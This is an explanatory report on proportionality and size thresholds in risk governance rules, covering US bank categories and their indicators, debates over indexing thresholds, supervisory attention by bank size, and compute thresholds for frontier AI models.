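# Proportionality and size thresholds in mandated risk governance, from banks to frontier AI developers

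## What proportionality means and how thresholds work

Proportionality is the principle that a rule's demands on a firm should match the firm's size, complexity and risk. Regulators apply it in banking, insurance, chemical safety, company accounting and, more recently, the development of advanced AI models. In each field the law imposes stricter duties on some firms than on others, usually by setting a threshold. A threshold is a measured value, such as $100 billion in assets, at which a firm, site or model becomes subject to the stricter duties.

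Proportionality can mean matching rules to the risk a firm poses and to the resources it has to comply. The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, focuses on risk in its guidance *Application of proportionality* (2026). Rules should fit a bank's risk profile and its systemic importance, meaning the damage its failure would do to others. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) also start from risk, but add that organisations should have the resources to carry the burden and that it should be light enough not to curb innovation. Both ideas favour light rules for a small firm with a small hazard, but if the hazard is large, the firm's risk favours stricter rules while its limited resources favour lighter ones.

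Rules for smaller firms can be simpler without being less strict. The Basel Committee holds that a simpler rule should also be more conservative, because it tracks risk less precisely. For example, the United States and Switzerland let small banks skip calculating capital against risk-weighted assets, but require a higher unweighted ratio of capital to exposures than the Basel standard requires (Beissinger, Coelho and Zamil, 2026, *Simple, resilient and proportional*).

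### Risk governance obligations and their cost

A risk governance obligation is a legal duty about how a firm organises control of its risks. It differs from a limit on the risk itself, such as a minimum amount of capital.

The US federal regulations in *Enhanced Prudential Standards for Bank Holding Companies* require a bank's parent company to have a board committee devoted solely to risk if its average assets are $100 billion or more. The committee needs a written charter, at least four meetings a year and at least one member who has managed risk at a large, complex financial firm. Its chair cannot have worked for the company in the previous three years. The company must also appoint a chief risk officer, who oversees the setting of risk limits and reports to both the risk committee and the chief executive, so that warnings can reach the directors even against the chief executive's wishes.

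The same rule requires an independent risk function, which in practice means the people who measure a risk do not report to the people who profit from taking it. A separate review function must check at least once a year how the company manages liquidity, its ability to meet demands for cash. Internal audit does similar work across a whole firm by testing whether the controls operate as management believes they do. AI developers typically must publish a risk framework in which they state which dangers they test for and what they will do if a model reaches a given level of capability.

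Much of the cost of such duties stays the same whatever the size of the firm. Small and large firms alike have to read the rule, write a charter for the committee and hold its meetings. *The Strong and Simple Framework* (2022), from the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), attributes part of the problem to economies of scale in understanding, interpreting and applying requirements. Supervision also takes up a firm's time. In *FINMA's supervision of small banks* (2026), Stefan Walter of the Swiss supervisor FINMA acknowledged to an audience of small banks that an inspection involves a lot of effort.

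The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the management of every US public company to assess its internal controls over financial reporting. Larger companies must also have an outside auditor attest to that assessment. *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), by the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, cites a survey of more than 500 respondents on internal compliance costs. Companies with $1 billion to $10 billion in revenue averaged $1 million to $1.3 million, and those above $10 billion averaged about $1.8 million. If each spent its group's average, a company with $2 billion in revenue would pay at least 0.05% of it, and a company with $20 billion about 0.009%. The cost is not wholly fixed, since companies with one location averaged about $700,000 and those with ten or more about $1.6 million.

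Siems (2025), in *Do Banking Regulations Disproportionately Impact Smaller Community Banks?*, found a similar pattern among small banks, using ten annual surveys that each covered roughly a tenth of US community banks. The smallest quarter of respondents (under $188 million in assets in 2024) attributed between 11% and 15.5% of personnel expenses to compliance, depending on the year, while the largest quarter (over $922 million) attributed between 5.6% and 9.6%. The gap was statistically significant in all ten years. There were also gaps in data processing, accounting and consulting, though not consistently in legal costs. The percentages are bankers' own estimates, and bankers who want lighter rules have a reason to guess high. That could explain high estimates overall, but it would explain the gap less well unless the smallest banks exaggerate more than the rest.

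### Why lawmakers sort firms

Lawmakers and supervisors usually give four reasons for asking less of small firms:

- A largely fixed compliance cost weighs more on a small firm, for the reasons just given.
- Harm grows with size. When a large bank fails, more depositors, borrowers and other banks suffer.
- Supervisors have limited time, and a rule that binds every firm equally spreads their attention thin.
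- Small entrants support competition. Siems suggests that compliance costs may have sped up mergers and held back the founding of new banks.

All four took shape in older industries, and whether they carry over to frontier AI needs separate argument.

### Two ways for a threshold to go wrong

Bommasani and colleagues define a threshold as a simple decision rule under which whoever exceeds a given value of some quantity gets more scrutiny. The quantity is called the indicator. For banks it is mostly total assets, and for a chemical plant it may be tonnes of a substance. The most common indicator in AI law is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) used to train a model. A developer can estimate it before training starts. The EU's AI Act sets a threshold at 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

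An indicator is a proxy for the danger that lawmakers care about, and the match is never exact. A dangerous firm may fall below the threshold, or a harmless one above it. The following invented example, with six firms, shows how to count both errors. Suppose lawmakers want to bind every firm whose worst accident would cost other people $100 million or more. The last column shows the true answer for each firm, which lawmakers cannot see when they write the rule.

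| Firm | Annual revenue | Hazardous material held | Cost of worst accident to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | $2,000m | 900 tonnes | $800m (dangerous) |
| Birch | $1,200m | 20 tonnes | $5m (harmless) |
| Cedar | $600m | 300 tonnes | $300m (dangerous) |
| Dogwood | $300m | 150 tonnes | $20m (harmless) |
| Elm | $80m | 100 tonnes | $400m (dangerous) |
| Fir | $20m | 5 tonnes | $1m (harmless) |

The lawmakers try revenue first, at three different levels, and then switch to tonnes.

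| Rule | Dangerous firms left out | Harmless firms brought in | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue of $500m or more | Elm | Birch | 2 |
| Revenue of $1,000m or more | Cedar, Elm | Birch | 3 |
| Revenue of $50m or more | none | Birch, Dogwood | 2 |
| 200 tonnes or more | Elm | none | 1 |
| 50 tonnes or more | none | Dogwood | 1 |

Every revenue threshold misclassifies at least two of these six, because revenue is only weakly related to danger among them. Moving the threshold only replaces one kind of error with the other. The best tonnage threshold misclassifies only one, because Elm holds a small amount of something very toxic and Dogwood holds a larger amount of something mild.

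The last column of the second table also gives every error the same weight, but leaving out Elm exposes other people to a $400 million accident with no added controls, while including Dogwood makes it set up a committee and hire a risk officer that it did not need. The 50-tonne and 200-tonne lines tie on the number of errors. A lawmaker who considers the first kind of error worse would choose the 50-tonne line, and one who worries mostly about burdening harmless firms would choose the 200-tonne line.

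### The choices in drawing a line

The first choice in setting a threshold is whether it applies to a whole firm, a single site or a single model. Bommasani and colleagues give examples from older US law. A workplace-safety rule partly exempts firms with ten or fewer employees from keeping injury logs, while a clean-air programme requires permits for each facility that emits, or could emit, more than a set tonnage of pollutant a year. The choice matters when a firm has several sites or models that each fall below the threshold.

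They advise matching the indicator to the purpose of the law. Headcount or revenue suits a law meant to shelter start-ups, test results suit one aimed at dangerous capabilities, and user numbers suit one aimed at wide disruption. The choice also depends on when the indicator can be measured. A developer can estimate compute before training, but it gets test results only once the model exists and user numbers only after release. A duty about handling training data is of little use if the developer learns only after the model is on sale that the duty applies. Who does the measuring matters too. Bommasani and colleagues point to an earlier AI policy in New York, where the regulated parties decided for themselves whether they were in scope and few of them complied.

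A law that combines several tests covers fewer firms if it joins them with "and" than if it joins them with "or". The Sarbanes-Oxley rule on auditor attestation uses both. According to the GAO, a company needs the attestation if investors hold $700 million or more of its publicly traded shares, or if they hold at least $75 million *and* its annual revenue is at least $100 million. The Securities and Exchange Commission added the revenue test in 2020 to spare companies such as biotechnology firms, which can raise large sums from investors years before they sell anything. "Emerging growth companies", mostly young firms, are also exempt for up to five years.

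A bright-line threshold applies automatically, so a firm can work out for itself whether it is covered. The alternative is designation, where a regulator decides that a particular firm or model falls under stricter duties. In the six-firm example, a regulator could keep the 200-tonne line and also designate Elm. This would eliminate the errors, but only if somebody had examined Elm closely enough to know that it needed stricter duties. The Basel Committee says that simple rules for sorting banks work well for most but not necessarily all banks, and that supervisors who keep some discretion can deal with the rest. The AI Act combines the two methods. It uses a compute threshold by default and also lets the regulator designate models on other criteria.

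A firm near a threshold may cross it several times, so a law also has to say how long the firm must stay above it before duties start, and how long below it before they end. A US bank holding company whose average assets reach $100 billion at the end of March 2027 would have until 1 April 2028, the first day of the fifth quarter afterwards, to comply. The duties end only after its assets have stayed below $100 billion for four quarters in a row. A lower tier, which requires a risk committee from $50 billion, gives a company until the ninth quarter, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Applicability*. Beissinger, Coelho and Zamil call such transitional rules essential, because without them firms would keep moving in and out of the lighter regime.

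A grace period delays the jump in duties without making it smaller. A cliff effect is a large jump in duties caused by a small change in the indicator. The GAO measured one in a sample of 98 companies that lost their exemption from auditor attestation. Their audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13%, in the year they crossed the threshold, after a rise of $80,000 the year before, when some were already preparing. The sample does not represent all US companies, and the fees cover the whole audit, so the figure is a rough guide to the cost of attestation alone. Some firms may respond by staying small. The PRA's *The existing prudential framework for small banks and building societies* (2021) calls this drawback of lighter rules a "barriers to growth problem", because the simpler the rules for small banks are, the more a bank has to adjust to when it outgrows them. Regulators can soften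 the effect by replacing a single cliff with several steps, as the Federal Reserve's *Prudential Standards for Large Bank Holding Companies, Savings and Loan Holding Companies* (2019) did with four categories of bank above $100 billion.

Finally, fixed dollar thresholds become outdated because inflation pushes banks over them without making the banks any riskier. Lawmakers can address this by indexing thresholds to rise automatically. The revenue limit for emerging growth companies, now $1.235 billion, rises with inflation every five years. The Federal Reserve's bank thresholds have not changed since 2019. In September 2026, Reuters reported that the Fed was drafting a plan to raise its top threshold from $700 billion to nearly $1 trillion, and its $100 billion threshold to about $150 billion for some requirements, according to *美联储，酝酿大动作* (2026) in the Chinese newspaper 证券时报 (Securities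 Times). Banks estimate that crossing the $100 billion threshold costs up to tens of millions of dollars a year. By December, the Fed was also considering indexing its fixed-dollar thresholds every five years, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026).

Compute thresholds go out of date faster, and they can become either too low or too high. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that the number of models above any fixed compute threshold will grow by a larger number each year, which could overwhelm the officials who enforce it. That is a reason to raise the threshold. But training methods also improve, so developers can reach a given level of capability, including a dangerous one, with less compute than before, which is a reason to lower it. No single number solves both problems. The indicator can also stop reflecting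 what a model can do. As *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) explains, early rules counted the compute used in pre-training, the initial stage in which a language model learns from a large body of text. Developers now get more of a model's ability from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, and from the compute they use each time the model runs. Bommasani and colleagues therefore want lawmakers to provide a way to replace the indicator as well as the number.

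## The 2019 US bank categories and how their risk indicators were chosen

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the main US law passed in response to the 2008 financial crisis, directed the Federal Reserve to set "enhanced prudential standards" for every bank holding company with $50 billion or more in assets. These are stricter rules on capital, liquidity, stress testing and risk management. The Fed varied some of them by size, but the standards applied to both a regional lender with $51 billion in assets and a global bank with $2 trillion.

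In 2018 Congress raised the general threshold to $250 billion, in the Economic Growth, Regulatory Relief, and Consumer Protection Act. It left exceptions below that level, which the Federal Reserve set out when it rewrote its own rules the following year:

- From $100 billion to $250 billion, the Fed must still run periodic stress tests. It may apply other enhanced standards if it finds them appropriate for financial stability or for the soundness of the banks concerned, after considering factors such as their complexity, riskiness and size.
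- From $50 billion, a holding company whose shares trade publicly must still have a risk committee.
- A global systemically important bank, one whose failure could damage the world financial system, faces the enhanced standards whatever its size.

The 2019 rule sorts every US banking group with at least $100 billion in assets into one of four categories. A group belongs to the strictest category whose test it meets.

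| Category | Test | Stress tests under the 2019 rule |
|---|---|---|
| I | Global systemically important bank | Fed's test and company's own test every year |
| II | $700bn in assets, or $75bn in cross-border activity | Fed's test and company's own test every year |
| III | $250bn in assets, or $75bn in short-term wholesale funding, nonbank assets or off-balance-sheet exposure | Fed's test every year; company publishes its own results every other year |
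| IV | $100bn in assets | Fed's test every other year; no company-run test |

A stress test estimates a bank's losses in a hypothetical severe recession. Other requirements also ease by category. For example, caps on a bank's exposure to any single counterparty apply to Categories I through III but not to Category IV, and Category IV banks may test their liquidity less often than banks in the higher categories.

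Category IV was the most contested of the four. Many banks argued that Congress had meant to free groups below $250 billion from most enhanced standards, and that the Fed could not apply those standards to a group because of its size alone. The Fed replied that the 2018 law lists size among the factors to consider, and that a large bank with no other warning sign should still face some standards, though lighter ones than its peers. One commenter instead asked the Fed not to relax any rules until the existing ones had been through a full business cycle. Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in 2023, was in Category IV.

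### The five indicators and the objections to them

The Federal Reserve gave two reasons for using total assets as a risk indicator. A large bank in distress hurts more customers and trading partners, has more assets to sell into falling markets and is harder to wind up. Large banks are also harder to run, so gaps in their controls are more likely to cause losses. Fed staff had estimated that stress at one bank with $100 billion in deposits would cut quarterly US economic growth by about 107%, making it slightly negative, while the same stress spread over five banks with $20 billion each would cut growth by about 22%.

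One commenter objected that the staff paper behind that estimate measured bank stress by the logarithm of deposits at failed banks and did too little to rule out other causes of a downturn. The Fed replied that using raw dollar amounts over almost six decades of data would have given the failures of 2008 and 2009 far too much weight, and it cited other research linking size to systemic risk. It did not really answer the objection about other causes, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the direction of the result.

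Several commenters wanted the Fed to use risk-weighted assets instead, a measure in which a US government bond counts as zero and a risky loan counts in full. The Fed declined because risk weights were designed to capture the chance that borrowers will not repay, not how hard a bank is to manage or how far its collapse would spread. Supporters of the size test added that it is harder for a bank to shrink its total assets for a few days at the end of a quarter than to adjust the other indicators.

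Size is also a rough proxy for complexity. The Fed published average complexity scores for the second quarter of 2019, based on a bank's derivatives, trading securities and hardest-to-value assets. Global systemically important banks averaged 104.7, other banks above $250 billion averaged 12.0, those between $100 billion and $250 billion averaged 3.5, and those between $50 billion and $100 billion averaged 0.4. The scores rise with size, but they also support the criticism of Category IV, because the average bank between $100 billion and $250 billion scored about a thirtieth as high as the average global systemically important bank.

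Cross-border activity, which the rule calls cross-jurisdictional activity, is the sum of what foreigners owe a bank and what it owes them. The Federal Reserve considered it a sign that a bank was operationally complex and could cause trouble if it failed, since authorities in one country may stop a bank from moving money to another. Banks objected mainly to counting the liabilities. They argued that borrowing abroad can be prudent because it diversifies a bank's funding and often pays for assets in the same country. They asked the Fed to leave out liabilities matched by safe local assets, such as central bank deposits. The Fed replied that nobody can assume such a match. Some foreign affiliates of US banks drew 75% of their funding locally, while others drew almost none. Another commenter thought the measure was too narrow because it omitted derivatives, which a bank could use in place of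 ordinary cross-border loans to stay under the threshold.

Short-term wholesale funding is money due within a year that a bank raises mostly from financial firms and other large investors. Deposit insurance generally does not cover it, and lenders can withdraw it quickly. The Fed weights each dollar by how soon it is due, the quality of any collateral and the type of lender. Foreign banks in particular objected that the measure does not account for what the bank does with the money. A bank that borrows for a month and keeps the money in cash is in little danger. The Fed responded that a bank's money is interchangeable, so tracing particular borrowings to particular assets is imprecise, and that liquid assets held today may be gone when a run starts.

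Nonbank assets are those held in subsidiaries that are not banks, such as securities brokers. Some of these subsidiaries face lighter regulation, and groups with many of them tend to have complex structures. Wachovia, which came close to failing in 2008, had $162 billion in such assets. Commenters objected that where an asset is held is a poor guide to its risk, because a retail brokerage's US government bonds count the same as a derivatives dealer's assets. They proposed exempting any asset that a bank could lawfully hold. The Fed thought this exemption would be expensive to track, because what a bank may lawfully hold depends on its charter and on legal interpretations that change.

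Off-balance-sheet exposure covers promises that do not yet appear among a bank's assets, including undrawn credit lines, letters of credit and some derivatives exposure. The Federal Reserve noted that companies draw on their credit lines in a crisis, as they did from 2007, so these promises turn into loans when banks are already under strain. Commenters said that much of this business is low-risk and that the measure might discourage banks from offering credit lines. The Fed kept it, reasoning that losing a credit line would hurt customers much as losing a loan would.

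The strongest criticism came from a commenter who compared all five indicators with SRISK, an academic measure of how much capital a bank would lack after a steep fall in the stock market. Only cross-border activity and short-term wholesale funding rose with SRISK. The Fed objected that SRISK assumes a market crash, so it does not measure how likely a crisis is, and that it does not directly capture the links between banks. Both objections are fair, but they do not show that the other three indicators would rise with a better measure. For two of those, nonbank assets and off-balance-sheet exposure, the Fed relied on examples and on research about credit lines.

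### Why one high figure is enough

Three invented banks show how the tests work together. None is a global systemically important bank.

| Bank | Total assets | Cross-border activity | Short-term wholesale funding | Nonbank assets | Off-balance-sheet exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lakeside | $240bn | $40bn | $45bn | $35bn | $70bn |
| Meridian | $160bn | $80bn | $20bn | $10bn | $30bn |
| Norden | $130bn | $5bn | $25bn | $78bn | $20bn |

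All three banks have more than $100 billion in assets, so each falls into a category. None is near the $700 billion in assets that would put it in Category II, but Meridian qualifies because it has more than $75 billion in cross-border activity. Lakeside and Norden are tested next for Category III. Both have less than $250 billion in assets, but Norden qualifies because it has $78 billion in nonbank assets. Lakeside, the largest of the three, is below $75 billion on every risk indicator, so it falls into Category IV.

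Commenters complained about cases like Meridian, which can enter Category II without ever having been in Category IV. One suggested using a weighted average of the indicators instead. With equal weights on the four $75 billion measures, Lakeside would average $47.5 billion, Meridian $35 billion and Norden $32 billion, so Lakeside would go from having the lightest treatment of the three to having the strictest. The Federal Reserve rejected averaging, essentially because each indicator is a proxy for a different kind of risk, and a low reading on one does not make a high reading on another any safer. It also refused to require a bank to exceed the thresholds for several indicators at once.

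The Fed had also asked for views on an alternative that would extend the scoring method used to identify the global banks in Category I, and place every other bank by its size and its score. Most commenters preferred separate indicators, which they found easier to follow. They added that the Fed had calibrated one version of the score for the largest banks, and that part of that version's formula used fixed figures where the other version updated them every year. The Fed agreed that separate indicators were simpler and more transparent, and most of the banks concerned already reported the numbers. With separate indicators, a bank can easily see which activity put it in a category, whereas with a composite score it has to work this out from the formula. The drawback is that a bank with $74 billion on all four measures counts as no riskier than a bank with almost nothing on any of them.

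The Fed set the threshold for each of the four risk indicators at $75 billion, which is 30% of total assets for a bank with $250 billion and 75% for a bank with $100 billion. It concluded that any bank between those sizes that reaches $75 billion on one indicator has a substantial concentration of that risk. The threshold also covers the banks responsible for the vast majority of each activity among groups with more than $100 billion in assets. Using the same threshold for all four indicators makes the rule easier to remember.

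Commenters called the figure poorly justified, and the Fed's explanation only partly answers them. It shows that $75 billion is a lot for a bank of this size, but not why danger should begin there rather than at $60 billion or $90 billion. It also doesn't show why the threshold should be the same for nonbank assets as for short-term funding, where each dollar has already been weighted for risk. The Fed based the $700 billion line on a single case, again Wachovia, which had $780 billion in assets when another bank bought it in distress and whose losses had shaken the financial system.

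The $75 billion tests apply only to banks above $100 billion in assets. If Meridian shrank to $95 billion but kept all of its cross-border activity, it would leave the four categories, even though its foreign business would be far larger relative to its size.

Whether a bank changes category depends on four quarters of data. Suppose that Lakeside's off-balance-sheet exposure in four consecutive quarters is $70 billion, $74 billion, $78 billion and $82 billion. The average is $76 billion, which is above the $75 billion threshold, so Lakeside moves up to Category III and must generally comply by the first day of the second quarter after the change. To move back down, it must be below the threshold in each of four straight quarters, so an average below $75 billion is not enough. Commenters had asked for at least 18 months to comply and for the Fed to overlook temporary spikes. The Fed turned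 down both requests because it wanted banks to be able to predict their own category and because an average already smooths out a brief jump.

### Governance duties start lower and vary less

Risk governance obligations start at a lower asset size than the rules on capital and liquidity. Before 2018 the Dodd-Frank Act required a risk committee at listed holding companies with $10 billion or more in assets, and the 2018 law raised that threshold to $50 billion. A listed holding company with $60 billion in assets therefore still needs a risk committee, even though it is in none of the four categories.

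They also change less from one category to the next. Every group with at least $100 billion in assets needs the dedicated board committee and chief risk officer described earlier. The officer must report emerging risks and weaknesses in risk management to the committee, and see that the company fixes them promptly. The federal regulations also require the officer's pay to be consistent with an objective assessment of the company's risks. A bonus that rose with the trading desk's profits would be hard to reconcile with that requirement. The Federal Reserve gave Category IV banks only narrow relief in this area, allowing them to manage some liquidity risks in less detail.

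The Dodd-Frank Act lets the Fed raise the minimum size for some enhanced standards if the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a committee of US financial regulators, recommends it. That power does not cover stress tests or risk committees, so any change to the $50 billion risk committee threshold has to come from Congress.

A second agency, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), has its own governance rules for the national banks it supervises. In most large groups, the main bank under the holding company is a national bank. The OCC's "heightened standards", adopted in 2014, apply to banks with $50 billion or more in assets. These banks must have a written risk governance framework that divides responsibility among the business units that take risks, an independent risk management unit and internal audit. They also need a written statement of how much risk they are willing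 to take, and at least two independent directors. The OCC can apply the standards to a smaller bank if it finds the bank's operations highly complex or otherwise unusually risky, so the rule combines a bright-line threshold with some designation.

In December 2025 the OCC proposed raising the asset threshold for its heightened standards from $50 billion to $700 billion. A national bank with $300 billion in assets would no longer be subject to them, but its parent would still need a risk committee and a chief risk officer under the Fed's rules. How much would be lost depends on how far the two sets of duties overlap. The Fed's rules cover the whole group, while the OCC's cover the bank that holds the insured deposits, and that bank's interests can differ from its parent's.

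### What banks' behaviour reveals about the cost

Banks have long complained that fixed thresholds encourage them to keep their assets just below the limit, as 证券时报 reported in its account of the Fed's 2026 plans. If so, their behaviour should show what the rules cost them more reliably than surveys do. *Watch What They Do, Not What They Say* (Alvero, Ando and Xiao, 2023) uses this idea to study the costs that the Dodd-Frank Act imposed at $10 billion and $50 billion. Banks that crossed the $10 billion threshold faced supervision by the consumer finance regulator and a cap on the fees they earn from debit cards, among other things.

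The method is based on a trade-off that growing banks face. A hypothetical bank might earn the most, $100 million a year, with $11 billion in assets, but $99 million if it stayed just below the $10 billion threshold. If the extra rules above the threshold cost more than $1 million a year, the bank does better to stay below it. A bank that would ideally have $13 billion gives up much more by staying below, so it crosses unless the rules are very expensive. The more the rules cost, the more banks cluster just below the threshold and the fewer sit just above it. Alvero, Ando and Xiao modeled this choice, fitted the model to the size distribution of US banks, and estimated the cost that would explain the distortion around the threshold.

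The estimated costs were substantial, but significantly lower than those banks report when asked. The obvious explanation is that banks have an incentive to exaggerate, since a bank loses nothing by giving a high number in a survey about regulation, whereas it gives up profit if it stays small to avoid a rule.

The lower estimate is reliable only to the extent that banks can control their size. A bank that receives more deposits than it expected may cross the threshold unintentionally. Fewer banks would then cluster just below it, and the estimate would understate the cost of the rules. The estimate is also net of any benefits from the rules. If depositors and investors trust a bank more because it faces stricter supervision, that benefit offsets part of the cost, but a survey of compliance spending would not measure it. Both effects could widen the gap between the estimate based on banks'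 behaviour and those based on surveys, even if no survey respondent exaggerated.

Mergers are a rougher sign of the same avoidance. According to S&P figures cited by 证券时报, banks with $50 billion to $700 billion in assets announced only 33 acquisitions of other banks and savings institutions in the ten years to 2026, seven of them in the last full year. People familiar with the Fed's plans attribute some of the caution to fear of crossing a threshold. The count alone is not enough to confirm this explanation, because few banks are that large and merger approvals face other obstacles.

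### Should the thresholds rise automatically?

Several commenters on the 2019 rule asked the Federal Reserve to adjust the thresholds every year for inflation, economic growth or the growth of the banking industry. Others warned that indexing could be pro-cyclical, meaning it could amplify booms and busts. For example, thresholds tied to the industry's assets would rise fastest during a lending boom, when banks are taking the risks that will hurt them later.

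The Fed refused to index the thresholds because Congress had fixed the $100 billion and $250 billion lines in law, and moving the others every year would have added complexity and uncertainty. It accepted that thresholds go out of date, and promised to review them periodically and propose changes for public comment. The thresholds did not change over the next seven years, while prices and the economy grew a good deal. Supporters of automatic indexing can fairly cite this as evidence that a promise to review thresholds is weaker than a formula for updating them.

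In January 2026, Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, reopened the question of how to set the thresholds in *Modernizing supervision and regulation*, a speech to California bankers (Bowman, 2026). She proposed adjusting them by nominal GDP, the size of the economy in current dollars, which grows with both prices and output. American Banker's *Bowman details regulatory relief agenda for community banks* quotes her calling this a "simple solution". She also doubted that a single measure such as total assets is the best way to match rules to risk. Banking Dive reported her suggestion that a more nuanced approach could consider a bank's business model and risk profile. Indexing would keep the size test and update it, while a test of business models would bring back the complexity that the Fed avoided in 2019.

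In February, Bowman (2026) told the Senate banking committee that inflation and growth had brought small banks under laws written for much larger ones. On 25 February, a U.S. House committee sent the full House the *Tailoring and Indexing Enhanced Regulations Act*, a bill to index statutory thresholds. On the same day, the *Letter to Prudential Regulators on Indexing* (2026) urged regulators to correct their thresholds once for growth since 2019 and then adjust them automatically. Otherwise, it argued, banks would keep moving into stricter categories even though their risk relative to the banking system had barely changed.

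In June, *Fed tailoring review could ease requirements for six banks* (Walker, 2026) named American Express and the US arm of Deutsche Bank among the biggest beneficiaries of the Fed's review. Reuters reported in September that the Fed was drafting plans to raise the $700 billion threshold to nearly $1 trillion and the $100 billion threshold to about $150 billion. According to 证券时报's account of that report, U.S. Bancorp, Capital One, PNC and Truist are the banks closest to $700 billion and would have more room to grow. Western Alliance and Zions could pass $100 billion without meeting all the requirements that now apply at that size. Pinnacle and one or two other banks already between $100 billion and $150 billion might drop some of those they now meet.

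The same account says indexing to nominal GDP would raise the top threshold by 37%, from $700 billion to about $960 billion. The same percentage increase would raise the $100 billion threshold to only $137 billion. Raising it to the reported $150 billion would therefore partly adjust for growth and partly loosen the rules, unless the Fed is rounding up generously.

The law also limits the plan, because only Congress can end the stress tests for banks with at least $100 billion in assets or raise the $250 billion threshold for enhanced standards. The Fed can change what it added on its own authority: the capital planning, liquidity and reporting duties that start at $100 billion, and the whole $700 billion tier. A bank with $120 billion could therefore be exempted from some Category IV requirements and still face a stress test.

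On 6 October Bowman announced that the Fed would consider new thresholds later in the year and reorganise its supervision. *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision* (Berry, 2026) described the reorganisation as a move to five regions. The Chinese news site Wallstreetcn reported that the review would include automatic updates every five years to follow inflation and economic growth. Bowman testified on 1 December that the proposal was still in development. The 2019 thresholds remained in force. According to EconoTimes, the proposal covers regulations that the Fed issues alone. The capital and liquidity rules use the same four categories, but the Fed adopted them jointly with the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, so changing them would presumably need a separate agreement among the three.

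Supporters of indexing argue mainly that inflation and growth push banks past fixed thresholds. Bowman told Congress in December that some thresholds had not changed in four decades and that this hurt small banks most. Banks also expect indexing to improve merger decisions. James Stevens, a partner at the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke, told Reuters that boards could judge a deal on its merits instead of on whether it would take the bank over a threshold. One banking executive argued that large regional lenders could then compete more effectively with the four biggest consumer banks.

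Critics of consolidation worry that these mergers, by leaving fewer and larger banks, could reduce competition, worsen service and make failures more damaging. Fed staff estimated in 2018 that one large failure does far more harm than several small ones with the same total deposits, which supports the last concern. That added harm has to be weighed against the benefit of letting two $70 billion banks merge with fewer new duties than they would face today.

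If prices rise by 3% a year and nominal GDP by 5%, a $100 billion threshold will reach about $134 billion after ten years if the Fed indexes it to inflation, and about $163 billion if it uses nominal GDP. GDP is the better index if the purpose is to catch banks whose failure would hurt the economy, because the harm depends on the bank's size relative to the economy that has to absorb the loss. It is less suitable for a duty such as having a risk committee. A bank that has doubled in size along with the economy is no greater a threat to the economy, but it has more staff, customers and business lines to control, and it can better afford a committee to oversee them.

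Updating the threshold every five years would leave a smaller version of the old problem. At 5% annual growth, the threshold would jump by about 28% at each update. A bank that crossed it in the fourth year could spend heavily on new systems and be below it again a year later. Annual updates would avoid this but create the yearly uncertainty that the Fed cited when it refused to index in 2019.

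## How supervisors divide attention by bank size, and the failure of Silicon Valley Bank

A bank's size affects both which rules it must follow and how closely examiners watch it. Examiners read a bank's internal reports, question its managers and test its controls. Risk governance obligations depend on them more than most rules do, because anyone can check from published accounts whether a bank has enough capital, but it takes an examiner to find out whether its risk committee ever challenges the chief executive.

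The Federal Reserve sorts the banks it supervises into four portfolios, each with its own staff and methods.

| Portfolio | Banks | How the Fed supervises them |
|---|---|---|
| Community | Under $10bn in assets | Exams scaled to risk with the help of a computer model |
| Regional | $10bn to $100bn | One lead examiner per bank and a small team; the same model suggests how many hours to spend |
| Large | $100bn or more | A dedicated team for each bank, constant monitoring, and joint exams that compare several banks |
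| Global systemically important | Eight US banks | A national committee coordinates the work |

When a bank moves from the Federal Reserve's regional portfolio to its large-bank portfolio, it gets more examiners and a different kind of examination. In its 2023 review of Silicon Valley Bank's failure, the Fed explained that regional exams look at one bank at a time, while large-bank examiners ask several banks the same questions at once, which makes weak practices easier to spot. Fed staff in Washington are also more involved in rating large banks. The Fed has limited staff for all this work. Between 2016 and 2022, US banking industry assets grew by 37%, while the Fed's supervisory headcount fell by 3%.

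In the euro area, size also helps determine which authority supervises a bank. The European Central Bank (ECB) directly supervises "significant" banks, roughly 110 groups that hold more than four-fifths of banking assets. National authorities supervise about 1,900 smaller banks under its oversight. A bank is significant if it has more than €30 billion in assets. A smaller bank can qualify if it is among the three most important in its country, is large relative to the national economy, does a lot of cross-border business or has sought European rescue funds. A bank can become significant by meeting any of these tests in a single year, but it must fail all of them for three years in a row to lose that status. The ECB can also take over the supervision of a smaller bank at any time, so the system relies partly on designation.

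### Whether more examiner hours make banks safer

Troubled banks attract more examiners, so a simple comparison of banks would suggest that examiners make them riskier. Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2020), in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, avoided this problem by using the Fed's 12 districts. A bank with $30 billion in assets might be one of the largest in one district but only mid-sized in another. Data on supervisors' time showed that the largest banks in each district got more attention than their size, complexity and risk would explain. The economists matched these banks with similar ones that ranked lower by size in their own districts.

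The top-ranked banks had 15% to 25% fewer bad loans as a share of lending, and their earnings were less volatile. Their share returns were also steadier, which suggests that they were not just smoothing reported earnings by adjusting their reserves for bad loans. A 20% increase in supervisory hours was associated with a 9% to 10% decrease in earnings volatility. The difference in risk was greatest in downturns, when failures do the most damage, and the extra attention did not seem to reduce the banks' growth or profit. However, rank within a district is not random. A bank that dominates its region may have more loyal customers or more cautious managers, which would make it safer regardless of how much attention supervisors gave it.

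In *Resource Allocation in Bank Supervision*, Eisenbach, Lucca and Townsend (2022) studied how the Fed divides supervisors' hours among banks. They fitted a model to records of hours worked. In the model, supervisors have limited time, extra hours reduce a bank's risk, and supervisors care more about some banks than others. If supervisors spend more time on a large bank than they would need to lower total risk, the model implies that they consider its failure worse.

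The economists found that supervision significantly reduces risk and has large economies of scale, so a bank ten times as big needs less than ten times the hours. They also found that supervisors gave extra weight to large banks, especially after 2008, when the Fed moved staff towards them. That shift increased risk on average across all banks. It may still have been sensible, because a large bank's failure does more harm, but it shows that some of the attention given to large banks is taken from others. The results depend on the model's assumptions about what supervisors want, which nobody can observe directly.

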